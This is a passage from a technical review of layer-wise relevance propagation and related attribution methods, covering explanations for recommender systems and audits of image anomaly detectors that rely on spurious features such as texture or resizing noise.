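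The paper also doesn't specify the rule used for the recurrent network's gates, a choice that mattered a great deal in the arithmetic tests on LSTMs. Nor does it give the hit rate for random guessing, which would be 50% for a customer with only two active inputs. A hit only means that the top input was right, so the rest of the map could still be wrong.

### Two groups of jewellery customers

The most detailed result comes from Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of two groups of the jewellery shop's customers. For one group, the first subnetwork scored one product clearly above the rest, while for the other it gave many products almost the same score.

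| Measure | Nearly equal scores (25 customers) | Clear favourite (29 customers) |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Certainty | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Diversity | 1.56 | 143.1 |

(The paper's caption attributes these figures to a recurrent model, but its text describes the first subnetwork, which is not recurrent.)

In the first group, an individuality of 1.27 means the biases had negative relevance equal to 27% of the score, so they counted against the recommended product. In the second group, the biases hardly mattered. The diversity of 143.1 means one input had about 144 times the average relevance of the other positive inputs. When the researchers set the most relevant input to zero, the scores in the second group changed sharply, while those in the first group barely changed.

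The team found the cause by examining the relevance values. Customers with a clear favourite had always interacted with a product that the shop was currently recommending, and that product was always the most relevant input. The other customers had only looked at products outside the recommended selection. For those products, the network receives the category, such as rings, but not the specific product, so these customers had no product inputs.

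Nguyen and colleagues propose splitting products and categories into separate subnetworks, which might improve the explanations of recommendations for profiles that contain only categories. They did not build or test such a network, and there is reason to doubt that it would help, because splitting the inputs doesn't add information about which ring the customer looked at. Adding an input for every product in the shop, including those it isn't recommending, would restore that information. The nearly equal scores may not be a fault, since a customer who has only shown an interest in rings has given the shop little reason to prefer one ring to another.

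The groups are also small, and the paper gives a single figure for each with no measure of spread. If the figures are averages, 143.1 could come from one customer with a diversity of 4,150 and 28 with zero. The finding about products and categories is more reliable because it held for every customer in both groups. A shop could have found it by comparing the raw profiles, but the relevance values showed which parts of them to compare.

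For the interior design shop, the paper reports that the biases and a few strong inputs in the personal-information subnetwork were particularly relevant, but it gives no figures. It concludes that buying interest in this shop follows daily trends rather than past interactions. Relevance describes what the network used, however, so even if the biases had a large share of the relevance, that would not show what made customers buy.

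### Recommenders that read sequences

Many current recommenders are transformers that predict the next item from a customer's ordered history, but there is little LRP work on them. The nearest examples are TransPer's recurrent subnetwork and studies of related tasks. *XNAP* (2020) applies LRP to an LSTM that predicts the next step in a business process, and a master's thesis by Kroon applies it to a convolutional network that predicts clicks on advertisements. Kroon's network fitted the existing data well but performed poorly on new data, so its relevance maps may partly describe patterns that don't recur.

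Tests of other methods indicate what LRP would have to match. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya et al., 2026) compared ten methods, including the related method DeepLIFT but not LRP itself. The researchers trained two copies of each recommender, one to produce the explanations and one to measure the effect of hiding interactions. They trained the second copy with a random 5% of interactions hidden so that it learned to handle gaps in the history. This avoids a common problem in perturbation tests, where the model is given inputs unlike those it was trained on.

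The evaluation sorted each interaction history by attributed importance, hid about 5% at a time, and correlated the importance of the hidden part with the probability the model then predicted. A correlation of −1 is best, and a positive correlation means hiding the supposedly important interactions lowered the probability least. The video task was to predict whether someone would watch a clip for at least 18 seconds.

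| Method | Network | 100 past videos | 1,000 past videos | 200 past films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | convolutional | −0.97 | −0.91 | −0.95 |
| DeepLIFT | convolutional | −0.98 | −0.93 | −0.80 |
| Attention weights | transformer | 0.93 | 0.18 | −0.95 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | transformer | −0.83 | −0.31 | −0.99 |

Attention weights are a risky way to explain recommendations, although they are popular and require no extra computation. *SlimPer* (2026) describes a large recommender for feeds and short videos. It uses attention weights to identify the past events behind each recommendation, but supports this only with spot checks.

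Pandey and colleagues list gradient methods only for convolutional networks and attention only for transformers, so differences between the two methods could come from the networks. They also averaged the probabilities over all test histories before calculating the correlation, so a good correlation doesn't guarantee a good explanation for any one customer. And they reduced each interaction's importance to a positive number, which leaves out evidence against an item.

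Tests of LRP on such a model should include a simple baseline. *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations* (2026) uses one that ranks the items in a customer's history by their general popularity. Removing a popular item changes which other customers the person resembles, so this baseline may find items whose removal changes the recommendation a lot, without analyzing the network.

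### Recommenders built on graphs

Other recommenders treat customers and products as points in a graph, with a link for every purchase or click. In LightGCN, each point starts with a list of learned numbers. Each layer then combines the lists of neighbouring points in a weighted sum, and the score multiplies the customer's final list by the product's, entry by entry, and adds up the results. There are no ReLUs, so the score can be divided exactly. Johnson and Cohen (2026), in *xLightGCN*, give each point v in the customer's neighbourhood the share

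aᵥ = cᵥ · (eᵥ · eᵢ)

where eᵥ is the point's initial list, cᵥ is its weight in the customer's final list, and eᵢ is the product's final list. They don't call this LRP, but it is what LRP-0 gives when the product's list counts as a constant. The same formula with the roles reversed divides the score among the points around the product. Each division adds up to the whole score, so a user should not add the two together.

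In an example from Gowalla, a dataset of places that people visited, the 15 largest contributors on each side reproduced 1.33 of a score of 1.91, or 69%. This is lower than the shares on each side would suggest, because the two sides are multiplied. For example, if the customer's list is the single number 3 = 2 + 1 and the product's is 4 = 3 + 1, the score is 3 · 4 = 12. The larger contributors account for 67% of the score on the customer's side and 75% on the product's, but together they reproduce only 2 · 3 = 6, or 50%.

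The division is exact for the trained model, but a purchase also affects the initial lists during training. Deleting the purchase and retraining could therefore change the recommendation in ways that these shares don't predict.

Most graph networks are nonlinear, and GNN-LRP explains their predictions by assigning relevance to whole walks through the graph. A walk might go from a customer to a ring, then to another buyer of the ring, then to a necklace. Such a walk resembles the explanation "customers who bought this also bought". The computation grows exponentially with the number of layers, so *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) introduces a faster search for the most relevant walks.

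### Debugging, reasons for customers and the law

A shop may want to debug its recommender, give customers a reason for what they see, or meet a legal duty of transparency. The evidence for LRP supports only its use in debugging, and only partly. TransPer found a real pattern in the network's input data, but nobody has shown that acting on it improves the recommendations. The next step would be to change the network accordingly and compare it with the original on new customers.

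Explanations meant for debugging can also include details that would be unsuitable for customers. Johnson and Cohen present their method as a tool for developers and auditors, and many of the contributors it identifies are other users, whose names a shop can hardly reveal.

Customers usually want to know why one product was recommended rather than another, which calls for contrastive attribution. Suppose a customer's interest in rings adds 0.50 to one ring's score and 0.49 to another's, while a past purchase of silver adds 0.10 to the first and nothing to the second. The interest in rings accounts for most of the first ring's score, but the silver purchase accounts for 0.10 of the 0.11 difference between the two scores. TransPer explains only single scores. *Why This, Not That?* (2026) compares several methods for explaining such differences, including SHAP and LIME.

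Customers may also want to change what they see. *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Session-based Recommendation* (2025) distinguishes items that are enough to produce a recommendation from items whose removal would change it. Relevance doesn't directly identify either kind, so the shop has to rerun the model without the items. Ye's bachelor's thesis, *Post-hoc explanations for sequential recommendation systems* (2025), gives an example that doesn't use LRP. Removing the three most important films from one user's history lowered the score for *Mulan* by 55.2% and moved it from first place to outside the top ten. Removing three other films would have been a useful control.

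A recommendation can be poor even when the explanation of it is accurate. *When History Misleads* (2026) tested two language-model recommenders that placed the right item in their top ten in only 6.7% and 7.7% of cases. Attributing the models' first choices to past events did not reliably identify the events that supported the right item.

Neither LRP study asked customers about its explanations. Leng, Liu and Ruiz did so for a different method in *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multigraph Attention*. Their recommender identifies which neighbours in its graphs and which attributes drove a recommendation, and a language model turns these into text. In a randomized experiment with 1,363 participants, these explanations increased both interest and how well people thought the recommendations suited them, compared with all the alternatives. They also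 improved trust and satisfaction compared with the strongest rival explanation. Explanations can therefore influence customers, but people can also trust a false one. One of Bharadhwaj's stated reasons for explaining recommendations is to persuade users to accept them, and a shop with that aim has little incentive to show the evidence against a product.

Nguyen and colleagues claim that TransPer helps shops comply with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which they say should enable people to check how their data is collected, processed and used. They didn't test this claim or analyse the legal requirements in detail. A relevance map shows at most how one recommendation used the data that reached the network. It doesn't show what else the shop has collected or what it does with the data elsewhere.

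## Explaining anomaly scores and auditing anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector learns from normal examples, such as photographs of undamaged bottles, and scores each new example by how much it differs from them. The user chooses a threshold and inspects whatever scores above it. The anomaly score is the natural thing to explain. In many detectors it is a distance rather than the output of a neuron, so the ordinary propagation rules, which divide weighted sums, don't apply to it. The distance layer in Bharadhwaj's recommender for product photographs raised the same problem.

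To apply LRP to anomaly detectors, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) rewrite three common kinds of detector as networks with up to three stages: features, distances and pooling. Each stage then has its own propagation rule, as described in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*.

### Features, distances and pooling

A density model estimates how common examples like the new one are among the normal ones. The usual version, kernel density estimation, places a bell curve on every normal training example xⱼ and adds up the heights of the curves at the new example x. The anomaly score is the negative logarithm of this sum, apart from constants:

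o(x) = −(1/s) · log Σⱼ exp(−s · dⱼ), where dⱼ = ‖x − xⱼ‖²

The squared distance dⱼ is the sum of the squared differences between x and xⱼ over all inputs, and s controls how narrow the curves are. The formula is a soft minimum. With a large s, its value is close to the distance to the closest normal example, and with a small s, more distant examples also affect the value.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on normal examples, it should reconstruct unusual ones badly, so its anomaly score is the squared distance between the input and the reconstruction. A one-class network converts the input into learned features that lie close to zero for normal examples, and its score is their squared distance from zero.

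| Detector | Features | Distance to | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density model | raw inputs | every normal training example | soft minimum |
| Autoencoder | raw inputs | its own reconstruction | none |
| One-class network | learned by a deep network | the zero point | none |

The backward pass starts with the pooling. Each normal example j receives the share

Rⱼ = exp(−s · dⱼ) / Σₘ exp(−s · dₘ) · o(x)

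so the closest ones get the most. The distance rule then divides each share among the inputs in proportion to their squared differences:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼᵢ)² / dⱼ · Rⱼ

Here xⱼᵢ is input i of normal example j. The distance rule comes from deep Taylor decomposition, with the normal example as the reference point. The gradient of the squared distance is zero at that point, so the usual linear approximation would assign every input zero relevance. Kauffmann and colleagues use the second-order terms instead, which reproduce the distance exactly.

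Suppose the new example is the point (3, 1) and the closest normal one is (1, 0). The squared distance is 2² + 1² = 5, of which the first input receives 4 and the second receives 1. If (2, 4) is also normal, its squared distance is 1 + 9 = 10. With s = 0.2, the score is 3.43, of which 73% goes to (1, 0) and 27% to (2, 4). The inputs now receive 2.10 and 1.33. The second input receives more than before because it contributes 9 of the 10 in the squared distance to (2, 4).

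The score of 3.43 is lower than either distance because two normal neighbours make a point look more normal than one does. Enough neighbours can make the score negative. If 1,000 normal examples all lie at a squared distance of 5 and s = 1, the score is 5 − log(1,000) = −1.9, and every input gets zero or negative relevance. Averaging the curves instead of adding them avoids this, since the score cannot then fall below the smallest distance.

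In a one-class network, relevance must also pass from the features to the inputs. Suppose the features are the hidden neurons of the small network from the background section, h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1. The score is 9 + 1 = 10, so the features receive relevances of 9 and 1. LRP-0 divides the 9 into 6 and 3 and the 1 into 2 and −1, so the inputs receive 6 + 2 = 8 and 3 − 1 = 2. Gradient times input would give (16, 4), which sums to twice the score because the score is a sum of squares. In their real one-class networks, Kauffmann and colleagues use LRP-0 in the last linear layer and LRP-gamma below it.

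When a detector computes distance directly on the inputs, a positive score can't produce negative relevance, so the map can't show evidence that an example is normal. It also doesn't show the direction of a difference. A sensor that reads 2 degrees too high gets the same relevance as one that reads 2 degrees too low, so engineers should be shown the normal value next to the relevance.

### Compared with what?

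Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, argue that technicians need a contrastive explanation, which compares the anomaly with a specific normal state, and that LRP doesn't provide one. They also object that the deep Taylor rules for one-class models don't guarantee that inputs with more influence on the anomaly score receive larger shares of it. They prefer Integrated Gradients, starting from the normal example closest to the anomaly.

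The first objection is weak for detectors based on distances to normal examples. For the squared distance between (3, 1) and (1, 0), Integrated Gradients starting from (1, 0) gives the two features scores of 4 and 1, the same as the distance rule. The rule already compares the anomaly with its normal neighbours, and the user only has to display those neighbours. The objection is more relevant to one-class networks, where the reference is a zero point in feature space that no technician could recognise.

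The second objection is partly circular, because Sipple and Youssef define an input's influence as its share under Integrated Gradients. Their experiments include a ventilation device with a faulty temperature sensor and an aircraft engine with a fuel-pressure failure. For each fault, experts marked the measurements that explain it. Integrated Gradients matched these labels more closely than SHAP and LIME, but the comparison didn't include LRP.

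### Where an autoencoder's error comes from

Kauffmann and colleagues treat an autoencoder's reconstruction as a constant, so each pixel receives its own squared reconstruction error, without a backward pass through the network. This map shows which pixels the network reconstructed badly, but not which part of the input caused the bad reconstruction.

Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders*, continue the propagation to answer the second question. They start with the same errors at the output, treat the original input as the constant, and propagate the errors back through the whole network. With m inputs, output i starts with

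Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / m

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction of xᵢ. They also have a version that uses the absolute difference instead of the square. Below the output they mostly use α = 1 and β = 0.

Reconstruction-error maps and LRP maps can highlight completely different inputs. Suppose someone changes one field in a database record, and the autoencoder reproduces the changed field perfectly but reconstructs two unchanged fields with errors of 0.3 and 0.4. Squared reconstruction error assigns 0 to the changed field and 0.09 and 0.16 to the unchanged ones. LRP can trace those errors back to the changed field.

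Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on logs of database queries, using a detector trained on about 10 million records with 21 features each. They altered one feature in each of 100 normal records so that the anomaly score rose, then checked whether that feature ranked among the most relevant. Plain reconstruction error did well when they set the feature to zero or a random value. It did poorly when they chose the value to make the detector reconstruct the other features badly, but not the altered one. LRP and SHAP did well in all three tests, and LRP was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than SHAP.

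The researchers designed the alterations in the third test to make plain error fail, so the test shows that it can fail but not how often it does. A real intrusion would also change several features at once.

They then compared the maps on MVTec, a collection of photographs of industrial products and materials with every defect outlined. The table gives average precision for the versions based on absolute differences. Average precision is 1 if all damaged pixels rank above all undamaged ones.

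| Defect | Plain error | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor, misplaced | 0.494 | 0.888 |
| Transistor, bent lead | 0.104 | 0.027 |
| Bottle, contamination | 0.148 | 0.369 |
| Bottle, small break | 0.206 | 0.340 |
| Hazelnut, hole | 0.455 | 0.240 |
| Hazelnut, print | 0.661 | 0.557 |
| Overall (ten defect types) | 0.298 | 0.328 |

(With squared differences, LRP's overall figure was 0.304.) LRP scored higher than plain error on five of the ten defect types and lower on the other five. Its overall lead depends on the misplaced transistors, without which plain error would average 0.278 and LRP 0.264.

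On images of hazelnuts, LRP highlighted the damage and the shell around it, while plain error highlighted the damage and the edges of the nut but marked fewer wrong pixels. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that average precision may be a poor measure of explanations. That may be true, but plain error would still work better here for an inspector who wants the outline of a small hole.

The propagated map shows where the badly reconstructed values came from, not what would have to change to lower the error. For example, if an input is 10 and its reconstruction is 6, the contributions that raised the reconstruction made the error smaller, but with α = 1 and β = 0 they still receive positive relevance. A user who has both maps can easily compare them, and a large disagreement suggests that a change in one place disturbed the reconstruction somewhere else.

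### Fraud, chemical plants and network traffic

Some systems that look for rare events are ordinary classifiers rather than anomaly detectors in this sense. If a bank has labelled examples of fraud, it can train a classifier on them and explain the score for the class "fraud" with the standard LRP rules. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Structured Data using Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Ullah, Rios and colleagues (2020) did this for credit card fraud and for customers who leave a phone company, using a convolutional network on tabular data. They found LRP more effective than LIME and SHAP, and much faster.

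The speed advantage matters for a bank that wants an explanation with every alarm. Effectiveness is harder to judge, because a fraud label applies to the whole payment and doesn't identify which details revealed the fraud. Researchers could alter a single field of a genuine payment, as Kobayashi and colleagues did with database records, and check whether the explanation identifies that field.

Researchers have used relevance to choose sensors in chemical plants. Agarwal, Tamer and Budman (2021), in *Explainability*, trained networks on labelled data to detect and classify faults, then calculated the relevance of every process variable. They removed variables with relevance below a threshold and retrained the network, repeating this as long as validation accuracy did not fall. The accuracy check makes this safer than relying on relevance alone, but the method can still remove a sensor that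 matters only for a rare fault if the validation data contain few examples of that fault.

Kopp (2021), in *Representation Learning for Content-Sensitive Anomaly Detection in Industrial Networks*, trained an autoencoder without labels on raw traffic from industrial control systems and used LRP to mark the relevant parts of the data in each alert. This could help operators, because these networks often use proprietary protocols with no public description. The autoencoder could detect anomalies by its reconstruction error, but feeding its compressed features to other detectors did not make them more accurate.

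*Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)*, a 2022 survey, distinguishes two uses of such explanations. During operation, users can see from them why the system raised an alarm. Afterwards, experts can use them to assess the system itself. The second use matters because detectors in this field can learn shortcuts too. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review, lists sensor-specific noise among the shortcuts that models exploit in networks of connected devices.

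### An audit of three kinds of detector

In 2020, Kauffmann and colleagues used their rules to check whether detectors with good scores had found the actual defects. They trained a density model, an autoencoder and a one-class network on each of two image collections, MNIST-C and MVTec. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits altered in 15 ways, such as with blur, fog or added stripes. MVTec has 15 categories, including bottles, zippers and wood. Both collections let researchers identify which pixels are anomalous.

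They measured detection accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a defective example scores higher than a normal one. Guessing gives 50%. On MVTec, the one-class network averaged 88% over the 15 categories, compared with 64% for the density model and 63% for the autoencoder. The researchers tuned the one-class network's last layer on a validation set that included some anomalies, which gave it some advantage.

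They then compared each relevance map with the true defect by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the map has the same value on every defective pixel and zero elsewhere, and 0 if it misses the defect entirely. Their measure of reliance on the wrong features is

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − overlap with the true defect

with both terms as percentages. The table shows one case for each detector. The overlaps follow from the published accuracies and scores.

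| Detector and product | Detection accuracy | Overlap | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, bottles | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| One-class network, toothbrushes | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |
| Density model, wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |

These were the highest MVTec scores for each detector. On MNIST-C the highest score was lower, 59.7 for the one-class network on stripes.

The individual maps are more informative. In a photograph of a bottle from above, a large contamination is visible in the centre, but the autoencoder's relevance lies on fine details around the outside. On a piece of wood with small holes, the density model's relevance lies mostly on the natural stripes. For an open zipper, the one-class network's relevance is strongest where the fabric meets the white background.

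All three detectors correctly gave these examples high scores. An inspector who saw only the scores would have no reason to doubt them, but an undamaged plank with unusually strong stripes might also trigger an alarm.

### Three detectors, three causes

The horse classifier trained on PASCAL VOC learned its shortcut from source tags in the data. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the faults in anomaly detectors come mainly from the models' structure instead, so more data of the same kind would not remove them.

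**The density model** suffers from a property of spaces with many dimensions, where the distances from one point to all others become nearly equal. The soft minimum can then hardly tell close examples from distant ones and behaves like an average. The average squared distance to the normal examples equals the squared distance to their mean, plus a constant:

o(x) ≈ ‖x − x̄‖² + constant

where x̄ is the mean of the normal examples. Suppose a pixel on a wood stripe is 1 in half of the normal photographs and −1 in the other half, so its mean is 0. A new photograph with a 1 there is perfectly normal, but the pixel still adds 1 to the distance from the mean. Thousands of such pixels can outweigh a small hole.

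The approximation requires s to be small enough that the remaining differences in distance hardly matter, but the detection results on MNIST-C fit it well. The density model's accuracy on two kinds of blurred digits was about 8%, far worse than guessing. Blurring probably moves a digit closer to the mean of all digits, so the model would rate it as more normal than a sharp one.

An autoencoder can produce a reconstruction that doesn't resemble any normal example, and the difference between the input and the reconstruction then has little to do with the anomaly. It can also reconstruct a defect well. For example, a large, even patch of contamination on a bottle is easier to reproduce than the bottle's intricate but normal rim, so the error is larger at the rim.

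The one-class network measures distances between features, and its feature extractor may discard the information that makes an example anomalous. For MNIST-C, Kauffmann and colleagues took the extractor from a network trained to recognise letters. Recognising letters requires little information about overall brightness, which may explain why the detector's accuracy was only 13.7% on digits with altered brightness and 17.4% on digits with added fog.

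Because the detectors fail in different ways, the researchers combined them by rescaling each detector's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the training examples, then averaging all three. The combined maps covered more kinds of features and overlapped with the true defects more often. On MVTec, the combination was less accurate than the one-class network alone but had a lower Clever Hans score, and the researchers rank it first when both measures are considered.

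That ranking is debatable, because detection accuracy is part of the Clever Hans score. If accuracy falls by 5 points and the overlap stays the same, the score falls by 5 points too, even though the detector has only got worse. Kauffmann and colleagues expect the combination to work better on new data, but they didn't test this. Averaging can also hide a defect that only one detector picks up. Rescaled scores of 3, 0 and 0 average 1, the same as three unremarkable scores of 1.

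### A bad detector or a bad map?

The overlap can be low even when the detector relied on the right pixels, and it depends heavily on the size of the defect. For a map with the same value everywhere, the cosine similarity is the square root of the defect's share of the image, so a defect that covers 4% of the image gives an overlap of 20%. This is about what the one-class network had on toothbrushes. A map that puts all its relevance on one pixel of a 100-pixel defect has an even lower overlap, 10%, although no relevance lies outside the defect.

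Some of the maps are also more trustworthy than others. The density model's distance is a plain sum over pixels, so the stripes almost certainly contributed most of the score for wood. For the one-class network, relevance passes through the layers of VGG-16, where different rules give different maps. The audit's most striking results, its three highest scores, all come from this detector and so depend on the least certain maps.

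The autoencoder's map divides the reconstruction error correctly, but contamination in the centre of a bottle could disturb the reconstruction of the rim. The detector would then have responded to the real defect even though the error appeared elsewhere. The results of Kobayashi and colleagues support this possibility. When they propagated the error back to the input, average precision on contaminated bottles rose from 0.148 to 0.369. They used a different autoencoder, so their results don't refute the audit, but they do weaken the bottle example.

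Testing a falsifiable prediction about the detector's behaviour would give better evidence. Kauffmann and colleagues did this in the 2024 preprint that also used BiLRP to examine PubMedCLIP.

### Splitting the score by frequency

The later study examined D2Neighbors, a close relative of the density model that averages the curves instead of adding them. The researchers kept the five MVTec categories in which it reached an F1 score above 0.9: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. (The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of defects found, and 1 is perfect.)

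On these products, most of the relevance was on the defects, but a considerable part was spread over the background. An ordinary relevance map can't show what the detector responded to there, so the team split the anomaly score among frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail at the scale of single pixels. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, calculates how much of each pattern an image contains.

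The team inserts this transform and its inverse in front of the detector. The two cancel out, so the score stays the same, but relevance can now stop at the frequencies. With Δ as the difference between the new image and a normal one, and vₖ as wave pattern k, the squared distance becomes

‖Δ‖² = Σₖ (vₖ · Δ)²

Each frequency receives its own term of this sum. In the example with the points (3, 1) and (1, 0), the difference is (2, 1). With two pixels there are only two patterns, one in which both pixels change together and one in which they change in opposite directions. The squared distance of 5 divides as follows:

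| | Changing together | Changing in opposite directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second pixel | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The totals on the right are the ordinary relevance map, and the totals at the bottom are the frequency map. Individual entries can be negative even though neither map has negative values.

The maps for D2Neighbors showed the true defects mainly at medium frequencies. Background relevance came mostly from high frequencies, which include the text on capsules, specks on pills and toothbrush bristles. If the detector relied on this fine detail, removing it should change the scores, even if the defects remained clearly visible.

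### Changing how the images are resized

The researchers tested this without damaging the images, by changing how software shrinks them. The detector works on images of 224 by 224 pixels, so software first shrinks the original photographs to that size. The researchers had trained the detector on images shrunk with a fast method that copies the nearest pixel and ignores the others, which leaves grainy noise. They then switched to a better method that averages neighbouring pixels, as a factory might when it updates its software.

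The average F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. The F1 score fell most for wood, from 0.93 to 0.67, and hardly changed for pills (0.92 to 0.91). This fits the explanation, because fine texture covers the whole surface of wood. A standard test would not have revealed the problem, because the training and test images were resized with the same method.

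The way the detector measures distance gives a further check. Compare one pixel that differs by 1 with ten pixels that each differ by 0.1. If the detector adds up absolute differences, both cases count as 1. If it squares the differences, the ten small ones add up to only 0.1, and with fourth powers to 0.001. Higher powers should therefore make the detector less sensitive to faint noise across the image. The results followed this order:

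| Detector | Original resizing | New resizing | With blur, original | With blur, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squares | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

PatchCore, a more advanced detector, uses a pretrained network to describe small patches of the image, compares each patch with a store of normal ones, and takes the largest distance as its score. It also lost accuracy, mostly on toothbrushes, where its F1 score fell from 0.89 to 0.64. Scores in the other four categories fell by 0.01 to 0.04. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that the extracted features respond strongly to the bristle pattern, so thin bent bristles no longer stand out once resizing has softened them. The frequency maps explain D2Neighbors, not PatchCore,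 so the accuracy figures are the only evidence for this suggestion.

The last two columns show the results of a remedy, blurring every image slightly before it reaches the detector, in both training and use. This nearly eliminated the drop for all four detectors. Some improvement was expected, because blurring makes the outputs of the two resizing methods more alike. Accuracy on the original images also stayed about the same or improved, which is more informative because it shows that the detectors did not need the fine detail they had relied on to inspect these products.

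The resizing test therefore supports the frequency maps and resolves the doubt about whether the maps for D2Neighbors were right. The same probably holds for the density model in the 2020 audit, which works in nearly the same way. The test doesn't show whether the maps for the autoencoder and the one-class network were right, because the later study tested neither model.

Part of the damage may also come from the threshold rather than the detector. Suppose normal images score 8 and defective ones 12, the threshold is 10, and fine noise contributes 5 to every score. Without the noise, the scores fall to 3 and 7, so the system misses every defect even though the gap is still 4. Lowering the threshold to 5 would separate the two groups again. Kauffmann and colleagues report that the new resizing lowered the scores of all images. They discuss adjusting the systems that use the scores, but prefer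 to repair the detector, as they did with CLIP. A factory that changes its cameras or software should still recheck the threshold on freshly labelled images.

Blurring would be a poor choice for products whose defects are fine details, such as hairline cracks or faint scratches. Frequency maps can also help identify these cases if the user makes them separately for the pixels inside known defects. If most of the relevance there is at high frequencies, a blur strong enough to remove the noise would probably also remove the evidence of the defect.
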